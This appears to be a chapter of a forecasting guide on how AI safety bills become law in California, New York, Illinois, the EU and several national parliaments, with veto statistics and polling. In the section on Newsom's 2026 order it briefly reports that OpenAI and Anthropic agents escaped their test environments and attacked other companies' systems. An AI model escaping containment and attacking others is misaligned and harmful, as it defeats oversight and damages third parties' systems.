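The governor acts on a bill after the legislature has passed it, and California's legislature almost never overrides a veto. The table's yearly totals come from *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* by Micheli (2025), a lobbyist and law teacher, and its 2026 figures come from the Daily Bruin's *Here's what to know about some of Gov. Newsom's final bills* (2026).

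| Year | Bills sent to Newsom | Vetoed | Veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,042 | 172 | 16.5% |
| 2020 | 428 | 56 | 13.1% |
| 2021 | 836 | 66 | 7.9% |
| 2022 | 1,166 | 169 | 14.5% |
| 2023 | 1,046 | 156 | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 1,206 | 189 | 15.7% |
| 2025 | 917 | 123 | 13.4% |
| 2026 | 1,160 | 120 | 10.3% |
| All | 7,801 | 1,051 | 13.5% |

(The Daily Bruin describes its figures as the total for a term, but they add up to the 1,160 bills that CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) reports for the year.)

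Newsom's veto rates are ordinary for California. Capitol Weekly reports that Gray Davis vetoed between 6% and 25% of bills a year, and Pete Wilson between 8% and 24%. A new governor could therefore veto twice as many bills as Newsom did in 2026 without that being unusual.

Governors veto a larger share of the bills that reach them late. In 2024 Newsom acted on nearly 1,000 bills after the legislature adjourned and vetoed 183 of them, about 18%, according to CalMatters (2024). He vetoed 189 in all that year, so he rejected only about six of the 200 or so that arrived earlier. Early bills are presumably less controversial, so the date itself may matter little. But legislators tend to pass major AI bills at the end of the session, so the higher rate is the better starting point for forecasting them.

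California legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but they last did so in 1979. LAist's *Legislators could override nearly every Newsom veto* found that nearly all the bills Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 had passed with more than two-thirds support. Dan Schnur, a politics professor quoted in the article, attributes the lack of overrides to party loyalty and self-protection. A lopsided vote in the legislature therefore gives a bill little protection from a veto.

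In Arizona, where Republicans control the legislature, the Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, had vetoed 137 bills by mid-May 2025, close to the single-session record of 143 that she had set two years earlier (Axios' *Capitol Roundup* (2025)). Kentucky also has a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature, but a simple majority of each chamber's members can override him. The Kentucky Legislature's *Vetoed* (2026) lists 32 measures that he vetoed in full in 2026. Legislators overrode him on 30 of them, so a forecaster who treated him as a veto player would have been wrong nearly every time.

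A later version of a vetoed bill can still become law. Newsom signed SB 947, a new version of a bill he had vetoed the year before. But CalMatters counted six bills in 2025 that he vetoed for a second time.

### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's governor vetoed the first of two bills to regulate frontier AI developers and signed the second. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both.

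| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 |
| Scope | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut the model down | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
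| Outside audits | Yearly | None |
| Liability | The attorney general could sue over harm caused by a model | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener made those amendments when the bill got off the suspense file in August 2024, dropping a planned state agency for frontier models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Fewer than 50 of the Assembly's 80 members voted for the final text, too few to override Newsom's veto. Most of the bills he vetoed that year had passed with enough votes for an override.

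In his veto message, Newsom agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could hold back innovation. SB 53 didn't address the first objection, since it uses the same computing threshold and puts its heaviest duties on even fewer companies. It reduced how much those companies had to do and how much they could be sued for. A veto message is an unreliable guide to what a governor would sign. A sponsor who had taken this one literally would have written a broader bill, which would probably have failed.

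When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also announced a group of AI experts to advise on a replacement. In its June 2025 report, the group favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January as a narrower bill, and added the duties for developers in July, after the report. Newsom could then say he was following the experts he had chosen. Wiener also removed a requirement for outside audits that would have started in 2030. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, although some industry groups still opposed it.

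The report probably made the signature more likely, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of weaker duties and softer opposition because all three came at the same time. A governor who vetoes a bill and commissions advice on how to write a better one suggests that he might sign a later version. In October 2024, someone forecasting whether California would enact a frontier AI law by the end of 2025 should therefore have given a probability well above the usual rate at which state bills become law.

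### Newsom's 2026 order

In September 2026 Newsom returned to outside audits and a shutdown requirement, two ideas in SB 1047, which he had rejected two years earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic agents had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued on 18 September, gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. He asked them about placing outside verifiers inside AI labs, checking companies' safety plans independently, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

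The order tells agencies to study amendments, which the legislature would still have to pass. It puts no duties on developers, so a forecast that California would require a kill switch in 2026 could not have come true through this order alone.

Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that California agencies produced an 85-page report in November and that four lawmakers drafted bills based on it. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare to carry out the new laws before they passed. He would like a special session, which could put a law into effect sooner. But the new legislature meets on 7 December and Newsom leaves office in January, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra is more likely to call one.

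Becerra has promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. Because he is the last veto player and his party controls the legislature, his promise is much stronger evidence that a bill will become law than a senator's press release. A reasonable forecast might be a 70% chance that California enacts a law strengthening SB 53 by the end of 2027, and perhaps a 35% chance that it enacts one requiring a kill switch by then. Both numbers are judgments, and the second is lower because California has often dropped the toughest requirements from bills before they were signed.

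In the earlier worked example, a modest law made a stronger one harder to pass. The opposite seems to be happening in California, where SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months when Newsom asked for more. The model could still be right, because it assumes that the actors' positions stay fixed, and the hacking incidents apparently moved Newsom's a long way.

### New York and Illinois

Each state gives its governor a different amount of time to act, so a forecast needs a deadline that fits the state.

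| State | Regular session ends | Governor's time to act | If the governor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 31 August, or mid-September in odd years | About 30 days after the session | The bill becomes law |
| New York | June | 10 days after the legislature delivers the bill, which may not be until December | The bill usually becomes law |
| Illinois | 31 May | 60 days after the legislature delivers the bill | The bill becomes law |

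New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul didn't sign it until December. New York legislators often wait to send the governor a bill they have passed while the governor's staff negotiate over it. The governor can then sign the original text on condition that the legislature passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, early the next year. A New York governor can therefore bargain over the text after both chambers have voted, unlike the presidents Tsebelis describes.

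Hochul used this power to replace much of the RAISE Act with language close to that of California's SB 53. The version that passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The agreed version dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and determined which companies it covers by their revenue instead of their spending on training. Parts of it are still stricter than SB 53, including a requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours and the creation of a state office to oversee them.

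A forecaster who said in June 2025 that the RAISE Act would become law that year was right, but the enacted rules differed greatly from the June text. For New York bills, it is therefore worth forecasting the signature and each major provision separately. A question about the RAISE Act that closed in September would have resolved as no because the bill was not yet law, even though nothing had gone wrong with it.

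Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, within the usual window for a bill passed in the spring. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

The late start may have helped, since companies have less reason to fight a cost that is eighteen months away. The California and New York laws may have helped too, because they already required developers to write safety plans. An Illinois auditor would therefore have something to check, and the extra cost would be smaller than in 2024. Industry opinion was also changing, and by September OpenAI and Anthropic had both said they would commit to outside evaluation. Any of these could explain why audits survived in Illinois after California had removed them twice,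 and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What the enacted laws have in common

All three laws focus on a few very large developers. They require those companies to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, with fines for violations. None of the laws requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model or gives injured people a new right to sue the developer.

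| Provision | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | In SB 1047, absent from SB 53, back under study in California |
| Outside audits | In SB 1047, removed from SB 53, enacted in Illinois |
| Liability for harm | In SB 1047, absent from SB 53 |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | In the RAISE Act that passed, removed by the chapter amendment |
| Published safety plans | Enacted in all three states |
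| Incident reports | Enacted in all three states |

Disclosure requirements survived everywhere, but rules that could block a release or make a company pay for damage did not. A forecast for a new state bill should therefore depend heavily on the bill's contents. If a bill in a favorable state has a 40% chance of becoming law in some form, its chance of becoming law with a ban on risky releases intact may be closer to 5%. Audit requirements have moved from the group that failed to the group that survived in about two years, so forecasters should not assume that this division is permanent.

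Four frontier AI bills, including SB 1047, have reached a governor's desk in these states, and governors signed three of them. That suggests a signing rate of about 75%, a little below Newsom's average for all bills. With so few cases, the difference justifies only a small downward adjustment to the usual rate.

### A selected sample

The three successes are much weaker evidence about the other 47 states. In 2026 one party controlled both chambers and the governorship in nearly forty states, and Republicans held most of these. One-party control isn't enough on its own, because only three states have passed frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois also have large legislatures with professional staff, and Democratic governors who had political reasons to act while Congress didn't. California is unusual even among these three because it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI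 companies, according to Newsom's order.

Studying only the states that passed laws leaves out those where similar bills failed or were never introduced. Suppose ten states each have a 30% chance of passing a frontier law and the other forty each have a 2% chance. About four laws would pass, three of them in the first group. Someone who studied only the states that passed them would learn what a successful bill looks like, but would greatly overestimate the odds in a state from the larger group. The remaining states may also be harder than the first three to pass such laws, since the most willing legislatures tend to act first. Federal attempts to override state laws could also discourage them.

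Using these laws to forecast Congress calls for the same caution, because Democrats enacted them while they held every branch and no minority could block a vote. Arizona has a divided government and frequent vetoes, so it is a closer match than California for the Democratic Congress that Trump will face from January 2027.

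## The European Union and national parliaments

About nine in ten of the European Union's legislative proposals that reach a conclusion become law, compared with a few percent of bills in Congress. Much of the gap arises because any member of Congress can introduce a bill, whereas normally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. The Commission has little reason to propose a law it expects to fail, and national governments that control their parliaments behave in much the same way. A forecaster therefore has to spend more effort predicting whether the body that controls the agenda will propose a law at all.

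### The vetoes in Brussels

A Commission proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council both agree to the same text. Voters elect the Parliament directly. In the Council, a minister from each of the 27 national governments casts a vote.

The Commission can also withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted, which makes it a limited veto player. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the Commission must justify a withdrawal and can't use it simply to veto a law it dislikes (Reh, Bressanelli and Koop, 2020, *Responsive Withdrawal?*).

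For most laws the Council of the European Union needs a "qualified majority", which means at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. According to the Council's *Qualified majority*, an abstention counts as a vote against, and at least four states must oppose a law to block it on population grounds. The 2026 population shares in *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) are 18.47% for Germany, 15.18% for France and 13.19% for Italy, or 46.84% together.

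| Who doesn't vote in favour | States in favour | Their share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 24 | 53.2% | Adopted |
| Germany, France, Italy and Malta | 23 | 53.0% | Blocked |
| The 13 smallest states | 14 | 90.4% | Blocked |

In the first row, the supporters represent well under 65% of the population, but the law passes because only three states oppose it. An abstention by Malta, which has 0.13% of the population, would be enough to block it. The three largest states can't stop a law alone, but they need only one of the other 24 as a partner, and they will usually find one if they care enough.

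A bill passes the Parliament more easily on a first vote, because it needs only a majority of the votes cast and abstentions don't count. No party group has a majority, however, and in the 2019–2024 term a bill needed the support of at least three groups to pass.

Nearly all the bargaining happens in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from the three institutions. The negotiators held 973 trilogues in that term. The Parliament and the Council still have to approve any provisional agreement, and they nearly always do.

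### How often proposals pass, and how long they take

The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* covers July 2019 to July 2024. The Commission made 468 proposals under the usual procedure, the Parliament and the Council signed 415 laws, and the Commission withdrew 43 proposals. Dividing 415 by 468 gives 89%, but that isn't an adoption rate, because some of the 415 laws began before 2019 and many of the 468 proposals were still pending in 2024. It's better to look only at proposals that reached an end:

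415 / (415 + 43) ≈ 91%.

This leaves out about 120 pending proposals. Leaving out unfinished bills badly inflated the earlier pass rate for state bills, but the effect is smaller here. If every pending proposal failed, the rate would still be 72%, and most won't fail. Unlike a bill in Congress, an EU proposal doesn't lapse at an election. After the 2019 election, the Parliament's leaders continued with 117 of 130 unfinished proposals, restarted 3 and asked the Commission to withdraw 10. A reasonable estimate is therefore that 85–90% of proposals eventually pass.

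Easy cases raise the rate a little. The two institutions agreed 118 of the 415 laws without a trilogue, including emergency Covid measures and routine rewrites of old laws. Excluding all 118 lowers the rate from 91% to 87%. Reh and colleagues assembled data on 1,288 proposals from 2006 to 2018 and found 151 announcements that the Commission would withdraw a proposal, which again suggests that roughly one in eight or nine fails this way.

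The high rate is compatible with strong vetoes, because the Commission consults governments before it proposes anything, and many ideas that would fail never become proposals. Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017), in *The imperfect agenda-setter*, argue that proposals fail mostly when the Commission is unsure what the pivotal government or party wants. The Commission can also learn from the early objections of national parliaments, which may send "reasoned opinions" complaining that a proposal goes beyond the EU's role. Van Gruisen found that these opinions predict opposition from the same countries' governments in the Council and make a withdrawal more likely.

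EU proposals differ much more in how long they take to pass than in whether they pass. In the 2019–2024 term, the average law took 20 months from proposal to signature, or 24 months excluding urgent laws. *Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) reports an average of 586 days, about 19 months, for 968 proposals that became law.

| Type of proposal | Average days to signature |
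|---|---|
| Agreed at first reading | 502 |
| Agreed at second reading | 1,055 |
| Regulation (applies directly in every state) | 555 |
| Directive (states write their own laws to carry it out) | 759 |
| No outside body gave an opinion | 440 |
| Four outside bodies gave opinions | 993 |

The median is probably somewhat lower than these averages, because a few extremely slow proposals raise them. The Council blocked a directive on women on company boards for ten years before it passed. But the averages cover only proposals that have become law, so they leave out those that are still stalled.

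This makes the deadline in an EU question unusually important. If the Commission proposed a new law on frontier AI in January 2027, it would probably pass eventually. But the chance that it passed by the end of 2028 might be only a little over half, since proposals that aren't urgent take two years on average. The chance that it passed with its toughest duties intact would be lower still.

### The AI Act, from 2021 to 2024

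The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI, put safety duties on "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, and required little more than disclosure from most others. It focused on uses of AI and contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, the large models that can do many different tasks.

The Council settled its position on the AI Act in December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By June 2023, when the Parliament voted 499 to 28 for its own version, members had added duties for the developers of the underlying models. The Parliament and the Council therefore added the act's most important safety provisions during the legislative procedure, and a forecaster who had read only the Commission's 2021 proposal would have missed them.

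In November 2023, with talks on the EU's AI Act nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted companies to follow codes of conduct instead. Two young AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were lobbying against the rules. Blocking the law required at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three countries had far more than that share but needed one more state.

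The three governments didn't block the deal, which negotiators reached on the night of 8 December after about three days of talks. Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, would also have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The three governments won some concessions. Companies could use a code of practice to show compliance, and open-source models got lighter duties.

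The December deal still needed the member states' approval, and forecasters had good reason to worry about it. In the same weeks, deals on platform workers' rights and on companies' responsibility for their supply chains lost their majorities in the Council. Both passed by the spring, after negotiators changed them. The Parliament's report lists five troubled deals from the parliamentary term that eventually became law and one, on social security, that governments rejected twice. About 300 laws went through trilogues in that time, so it is reasonable to give a provisional agreement well over a 95% chance of becoming law, with a small allowance for delay and weakening. Ambassadors from all 27 states approved the AI Act's text on 2 February 2024.

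The European elections of June 2024 put all sides under time pressure. If the Parliament had not passed the act by its last sitting in April, the act would probably have survived, since most unfinished proposals do. But new members would have had to take it up in the autumn, perhaps with a majority less friendly to regulation, and the governments that disliked the rules on models could have reopened them. Its supporters therefore had much more to lose from delay than from a compromise on codes of practice.

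The Parliament passed the act in March by 523 to 46, and the Council adopted it in May. It took effect on 1 August 2024. The act took nearly 38 months to go from proposal to signature, about twice the average. The number of interested parties may have slowed it, as it was one of a handful of proposals on which more than four of the Parliament's committees gave opinions.

In November 2023 a sensible forecast might have given the act a 90% chance of passing eventually, a 75% chance of passing before the election, and a 55% chance of doing so with binding duties on general-purpose models. These numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. The French, German and Italian paper should have lowered the last figure a lot and the first hardly at all.

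### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier for people harmed by an AI system to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused what the AI system did.

The proposal made little progress. Many governments showed no enthusiasm for it, and the Parliament waited for the AI Act and then disagreed about whether the directive was still needed. On 11 February 2025 the Commission put it on a list of proposals to withdraw, saying it foresaw no agreement. Lider's *European Commission in the trash 37 legislative proposals rejected* (2025) counted 37 withdrawals and described them as part of a drive to cut bureaucracy. The Commission formally withdrew the directive that October.

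So the Commission decided the outcome, and no minister or member of the Parliament had to vote the proposal down. The timing was typical, because a new Commission reviews what its predecessor left behind, and this one had taken office in December 2024. Reh and colleagues found that this cycle helps explain withdrawals, as does Euroscepticism among voters, which makes the Commission more eager to look restrained.

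In their data, the Commission announced the withdrawal of about 4% of eligible proposals in an average year, so an old proposal that nobody is negotiating is still unlikely to be withdrawn in any particular year. The Commission nearly always follows through once it announces a withdrawal. After 151 announcements, only 8 proposals (about 5%) stayed alive. A forecaster who gave the directive a 40% chance of becoming law in January 2025 should have gone below 5% on 11 February, without waiting for the formal withdrawal in October.

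California legislators dropped liability for harm from their frontier AI bill before it passed, so an EU rule that lets people sue is probably less likely to pass too.

### The digital omnibus and the August deadline

The AI Act took effect in stages, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards were supposed to show companies how to comply. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the two European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025.

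On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of a package called the digital omnibus. One half of the package amended the AI Act, and the other dealt with data and privacy.

The AI half moved quickly. Conventus Law reports that the Council adopted its position on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. When the talks began, both already agreed on the new dates. They disagreed about AI built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys, which have their own safety laws. Casovan explains in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the Parliament wanted to move these products out of the AI Act's direct scope, and the Council and the Commission refused.

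On 28 April the negotiators gave up after 12 hours. The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) accurately reported "deep divisions", but these weren't about the delay. Casovan saw a fairly clear path to a simpler agreement at the next meeting, and negotiators reached one early on 7 May.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Provisional agreement |
| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors approve it |
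| 2 June | Parliament's committees approve it, 93 to 4 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves it, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | Council adopts it |
| 24 July | The EU publishes the law |
| 27 July | It takes effect |
| 2 August | The duties for high-risk systems would have started |

The law took effect six days before the deadline, according to the dates in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The institutions took about 231 days from proposal to signature, less than half the average for a regulation.

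EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, which carries the Council's announcement, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but for medical devices, toys and lifts the Parliament got only a procedure for removing overlapping rules later. The law also bans, from December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A forecast that the EU would "weaken the AI Act" would have been mostly right, but it would have missed this new ban.

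### What the deadline did to the bargaining

Failure to pass the AI omnibus would have changed EU policy, unlike in the worked examples about Congress, where current policy continues if nothing passes. Angene (2026) pointed out in *The Digital AI Omnibus* that the high-risk duties would have applied as written on 2 August if the institutions hadn't formally adopted the omnibus by then.

Suppose the Parliament and the Council both valued the delay at 10 points. A full exemption for products would have added 4 points for the Parliament and subtracted 4 for the Council.

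| Outcome | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Delay with full exemption | 14 | 6 |
| Delay with no exemption | 10 | 10 |
| No deal by 2 August | 0 | 0 |

Either deal was much better for both sides than no deal. In January a failed meeting would have done little harm, because they could have met again in February. By May each failed meeting used up time they needed for the votes and translations, so holding out over 4 points risked losing 10. The deadline made an agreement likely but didn't determine its terms. In this example both sides were equally worried about reaching August without a deal, and the actual compromise on products was closer to the Council's position.

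The Greens and The Left had no reason to fear the deadline, because they thought the AI Act needed no changes. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports their complaint that the EU had "yielded to blackmail". They preferred no deal but had too few votes to prevent one. Several groups on the right thought the changes didn't go far enough, and one of them, the ECR, had said it would abstain, which helps explain the 174 abstentions. Even if all 174 abstainers had voted against the changes, they would have passed by 423 to 231.

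The other half of the omnibus, on data, makes a good comparison because the Commission proposed it on the same day but it had no August deadline. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the member states agreed on their position on the data half only on 21 October 2026, after eleven months. By then the AI half had been law for almost three months. The deadline probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it, since the data half would also loosen privacy rules and is therefore more controversial. The Council said it gave the AI half priority because of the August date, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU Digital Omnibus deal* gives the same reason for the AI half's speed.

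The failed meeting in April should have changed forecasts only a little. A forecast of 90% that the delay would be in force by 2 August might have fallen to 80%, then risen to about 97% on 7 May.

The EU could delay the duties again. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. In October 2026 the standards bodies published one of the missing standards, and the rest were still in development. If most are still missing in early 2027, the Commission will face the same problem before December 2027, and it now knows that it can change the date in eight months. A one-in-four chance of another delay seems reasonable. The rules on general-purpose models, which are closest to AI safety, have applied since August 2025 and weren't part of the delay.

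### When the government controls the timetable

In a parliamentary system, the government holds office because a majority in parliament supports or at least tolerates it. The government usually decides which bills get parliamentary time, and its members vote for them. If one party has a solid majority, the legislature has in effect a single veto player, and a forecaster learns little about a bill's chances by counting votes for it.

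In the **United Kingdom**, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models and won 411 of 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, the government said it would seek to legislate on those models. But its accompanying list of about forty bills didn't include an AI bill, and that omission predicted the outcome better than the speech did. In June 2025 ministers postponed the promised legislation in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and by the end of 2025 they had introduced neither.

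No opponent had the votes to stop ministers, but ministers had other priorities, including good relations with the Trump administration and a long fight with musicians and writers over the use of their work to train AI. The government's control also affects bills it doesn't support. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, got an AI regulation bill through the House of Lords in May 2024, but it had no government time in the Commons and died that month when the prime minister called an election. He reintroduced it in 2025.

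In **Canada**, Justin Trudeau's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act would have put duties on companies with "high-impact" AI systems. Trudeau's Liberals didn't have a majority, and the bill was still in a House of Commons committee in late 2024. By then the Conservatives were blocking most business in the House in a dispute over government documents.

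On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed every unfinished government bill. The timing of his departure, which had nothing to do with AI policy, decided the outcome. The Liberals won the April election under Mark Carney, but his new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he wouldn't bring the old act back as a whole. A forecaster who correctly predicted the Liberal win would still have been wrong to expect the bill to return.

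**Japan** shows how quickly a government can pass an AI bill it supports. The cabinet approved the bill on 28 February 2025, the lower house passed it in April and the upper house passed it on 28 May. The governing coalition had lost its lower-house majority the previous October, so it needed some opposition votes and wrote a bill that was easy to support. The act promotes AI research, sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and lets the government investigate misuse, but it contains no fines. Because the text the cabinet approved in February settled both outcomes, a forecast of "an AI law in Japan in 2025" would have been right and a forecast of binding safety duties would have been wrong.

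### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea and Brazil have directly elected presidents, so their governments don't control the timetable in the same way.

**South Korea**'s National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and 12 days after the assembly impeached him. The bill passed despite the crisis because the two main parties agreed on it. They had already merged 19 AI bills into one, and a committee had approved it before the crisis began. The opposition also held a majority of the seats. A forecaster who considered only whether the government would survive would probably have expected the bill to fail. The acting president signed the act in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. It requires developers of the most powerful systems to manage safety risks, though its maximum fine is only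 30 million won, about $20,000.

An earlier Korean bill faced little opposition and got through a subcommittee in 2023, but it lapsed when the assembly's term ended in May 2024.

In **Brazil**, the Senate passed a broad AI bill on 10 December 2024. Its author, Rodrigo Pacheco, controlled the agenda as the Senate's president, and he had a reason to hold the vote before his term in that post ended on 1 February 2025.

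The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, whose president sent it to a special committee in 2025. The Chamber hadn't voted by the end of that year. If it amends the bill, the Senate has to consider the changes, and the country's president can then veto all or part of the text. So Senate passage was much weaker evidence that the bill would become law than it seemed, as it is in Washington. However, the Chamber's rules let bills from the Senate carry over to the next legislature, so the election of October 2026 was a weaker deadline than the end of a Congress.

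| Country | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Promised in 2024, no bill by the end of 2025 | The government's priorities |
| Canada | Bill died on 6 January 2025 | The prime minister's resignation and prorogation |
| Japan | Act passed on 28 May 2025 | The cabinet's choice of a mild bill |
| South Korea | Act passed on 26 December 2024 | Agreement between the two main parties |
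| Brazil | Senate passed a bill on 10 December 2024, Chamber hadn't voted by the end of 2025 | The president of each chamber |

### Forecasting with one veto player

For a government bill in a parliamentary system, the chance of enactment by a given date is roughly

P(law) = P(government survives long enough) × P(it makes the bill a priority | survives) × P(parliament passes it | both).

A hazard rate can model the first factor, as it did the congressional calendar. If a government has a constant monthly hazard *h* of falling, its chance of lasting *n* months is e⁻ʰⁿ. The table uses invented inputs to compare a secure majority government with a shaky minority one, each of which needs 18 months to write and pass an AI bill.

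| | Majority government | Minority government |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly hazard of falling | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Survives 18 months | 91% | 49% |
| Makes the bill a priority | 40% | 40% |
| Parliament passes it | 97% | 80% |
| **Bill becomes law** | **35%** | **16%** |

For the majority government, perfect support in parliament would raise the forecast only from 35% to 37%. If the government became twice as likely to make the bill a priority, the forecast would double to 71%. Research time should therefore go to what the prime minister and the responsible minister want, what else they need to pass that year, and whether officials have published a draft. For the minority government, the date of the next confidence vote and the demands of the parties that keep it in office matter almost as much.

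The first factor also has to include changes of leader. A party can stay in power and replace its prime minister, as the Liberals did in Canada, and the new leader may drop their predecessor's bills. The formula leaves out bills that a later government revives, so forecasts for questions with distant deadlines should be slightly higher.

Introduction is a poor signal of enactment in Congress, but a much stronger one when a majority government introduces the bill. By then the government has usually settled its internal arguments and reserved parliamentary time, so the chance of enactment may jump from 35% to 90% in one day. If an AI bill is missing from the government's programme for a session, forecasters should give it only a few percent chance of becoming law that session, even if a large majority of voters and members of parliament say they want one.

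## Why public support and advocates' attention can mislead

Most Americans have wanted rules for AI safety since at least 2025, and Congress has still not passed an AI safety law. Polls and news coverage are some evidence of a bill's chances, but probably weaker evidence than people think.

### Agreement and importance

In September 2026, 86% of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans. The same month, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)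 found that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

These figures are 20 points apart, and the wording probably explains much of the gap. "Independent safety standards" sounds like a benefit, while "more regulation" sounds like a burden to some people. The differences between the three polls therefore aren't good evidence that support fell in October.

Public support for AI safety rules was already high before the recent alarm. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Congress passed no AI safety law that year. Majority support is so common for AI safety proposals that forecasters can't use it to predict which ones will pass.

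People also agree less when pollsters ask for details. Navigator Research let people pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI. Just under half chose independent experts, a third chose a new federal agency and 21% chose the AI companies themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them only to slow down. A member of Congress could vote against almost any particular bill and still claim to want what most voters want.

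None of these questions measures how much people care. Navigator Research measured that separately by asking people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

| Issue | Share putting it in their top five |
|---|---|
| AI, December 2025 | 7% |
| AI, August 2026 | 11% |
| AI, September 2026 | 16% |
| AI, October 2026 | 21% |
| Healthcare, October 2026 | 41% |
| Jobs and the economy, October 2026 | 44% |
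| Inflation and the cost of living, October 2026 | 61% |

Between December and October, support for more regulation rose by six points, while the share calling AI a priority tripled. The second change matters more to a forecaster, though AI was still far behind the cost of living as a priority.

In other polls from the weeks around the election, voters' top concerns were also issues other than AI. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about 40% of voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 30% named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 30% for all other issues combined, including AI.

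Legislators act on what they believe voters care about, which may differ from what polls find. In April, before the surge of concern, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, against 93% for inflation. But LaCasse reports that Rep. Bill Foster, who wants a select committee on AI, told Politico that AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, for voters back home. Foster may be right about his district, but people who worry about AI have more reason to talk to him than to most members.

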